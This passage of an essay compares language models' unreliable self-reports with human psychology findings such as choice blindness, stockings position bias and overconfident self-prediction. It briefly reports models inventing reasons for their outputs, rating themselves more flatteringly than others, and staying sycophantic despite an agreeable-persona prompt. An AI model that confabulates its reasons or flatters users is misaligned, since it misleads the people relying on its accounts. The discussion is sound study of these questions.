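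One could test the argument directly by improving a model's self-knowledge and then measuring its choices. The acquiescence gap would suit this test, because a model is inconsistent if it affirms something more readily when the affirming answer is "yes". If training a model to report its own gap reduced that gap more than training it to report another model's gap did, that would be evidence against the argument.

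### The same gaps in people

People fail many of these tests too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their behaviour using shared ideas about causes, and that outside observers tend to give the same explanations. Mayne and colleagues found something similar when they swapped one model's explanations for another's.

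Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they usually gave reasons for the choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. Psychologists call this choice blindness. It is similar to what happened when the model produced a made-up reason for having meant to say "bread".

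People's predictions of their own choices are no better. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) asked students whether they would buy a daffodil at a coming charity sale. Of those asked, 83% said they would, and on average they expected 56% of their fellow students to buy one. Only 43% of those asked did. As with the models, the answers about others were less flattering, and here they were also more accurate.

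Students and shoppers are still considered agents despite these errors. If agency required accurate self-accounts, hardly anyone would have it, so a model's inaccurate self-accounts can't show that it lacks agency. But the human cases don't support the idea that reflection brings consistency, since people reflect on themselves a great deal and still misreport their reasons and overestimate their virtues.

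People's intentions partly govern their behaviour. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. In Han and colleagues' persona experiment, by contrast, a prompt that made models describe themselves as much more agreeable barely affected their sycophancy.

Comparing models with people in this way is a little unfair. Someone who intends to take up running remembers the plan the next morning, can leave her shoes by the door, and may have a friend who asks how it went. A model tested in a separate conversation usually has no memory of what it said, so its failure to follow through is more like forgetting a promise than breaking one. A fair comparison would require letting the model keep a record of its commitments and consult it before each choice.
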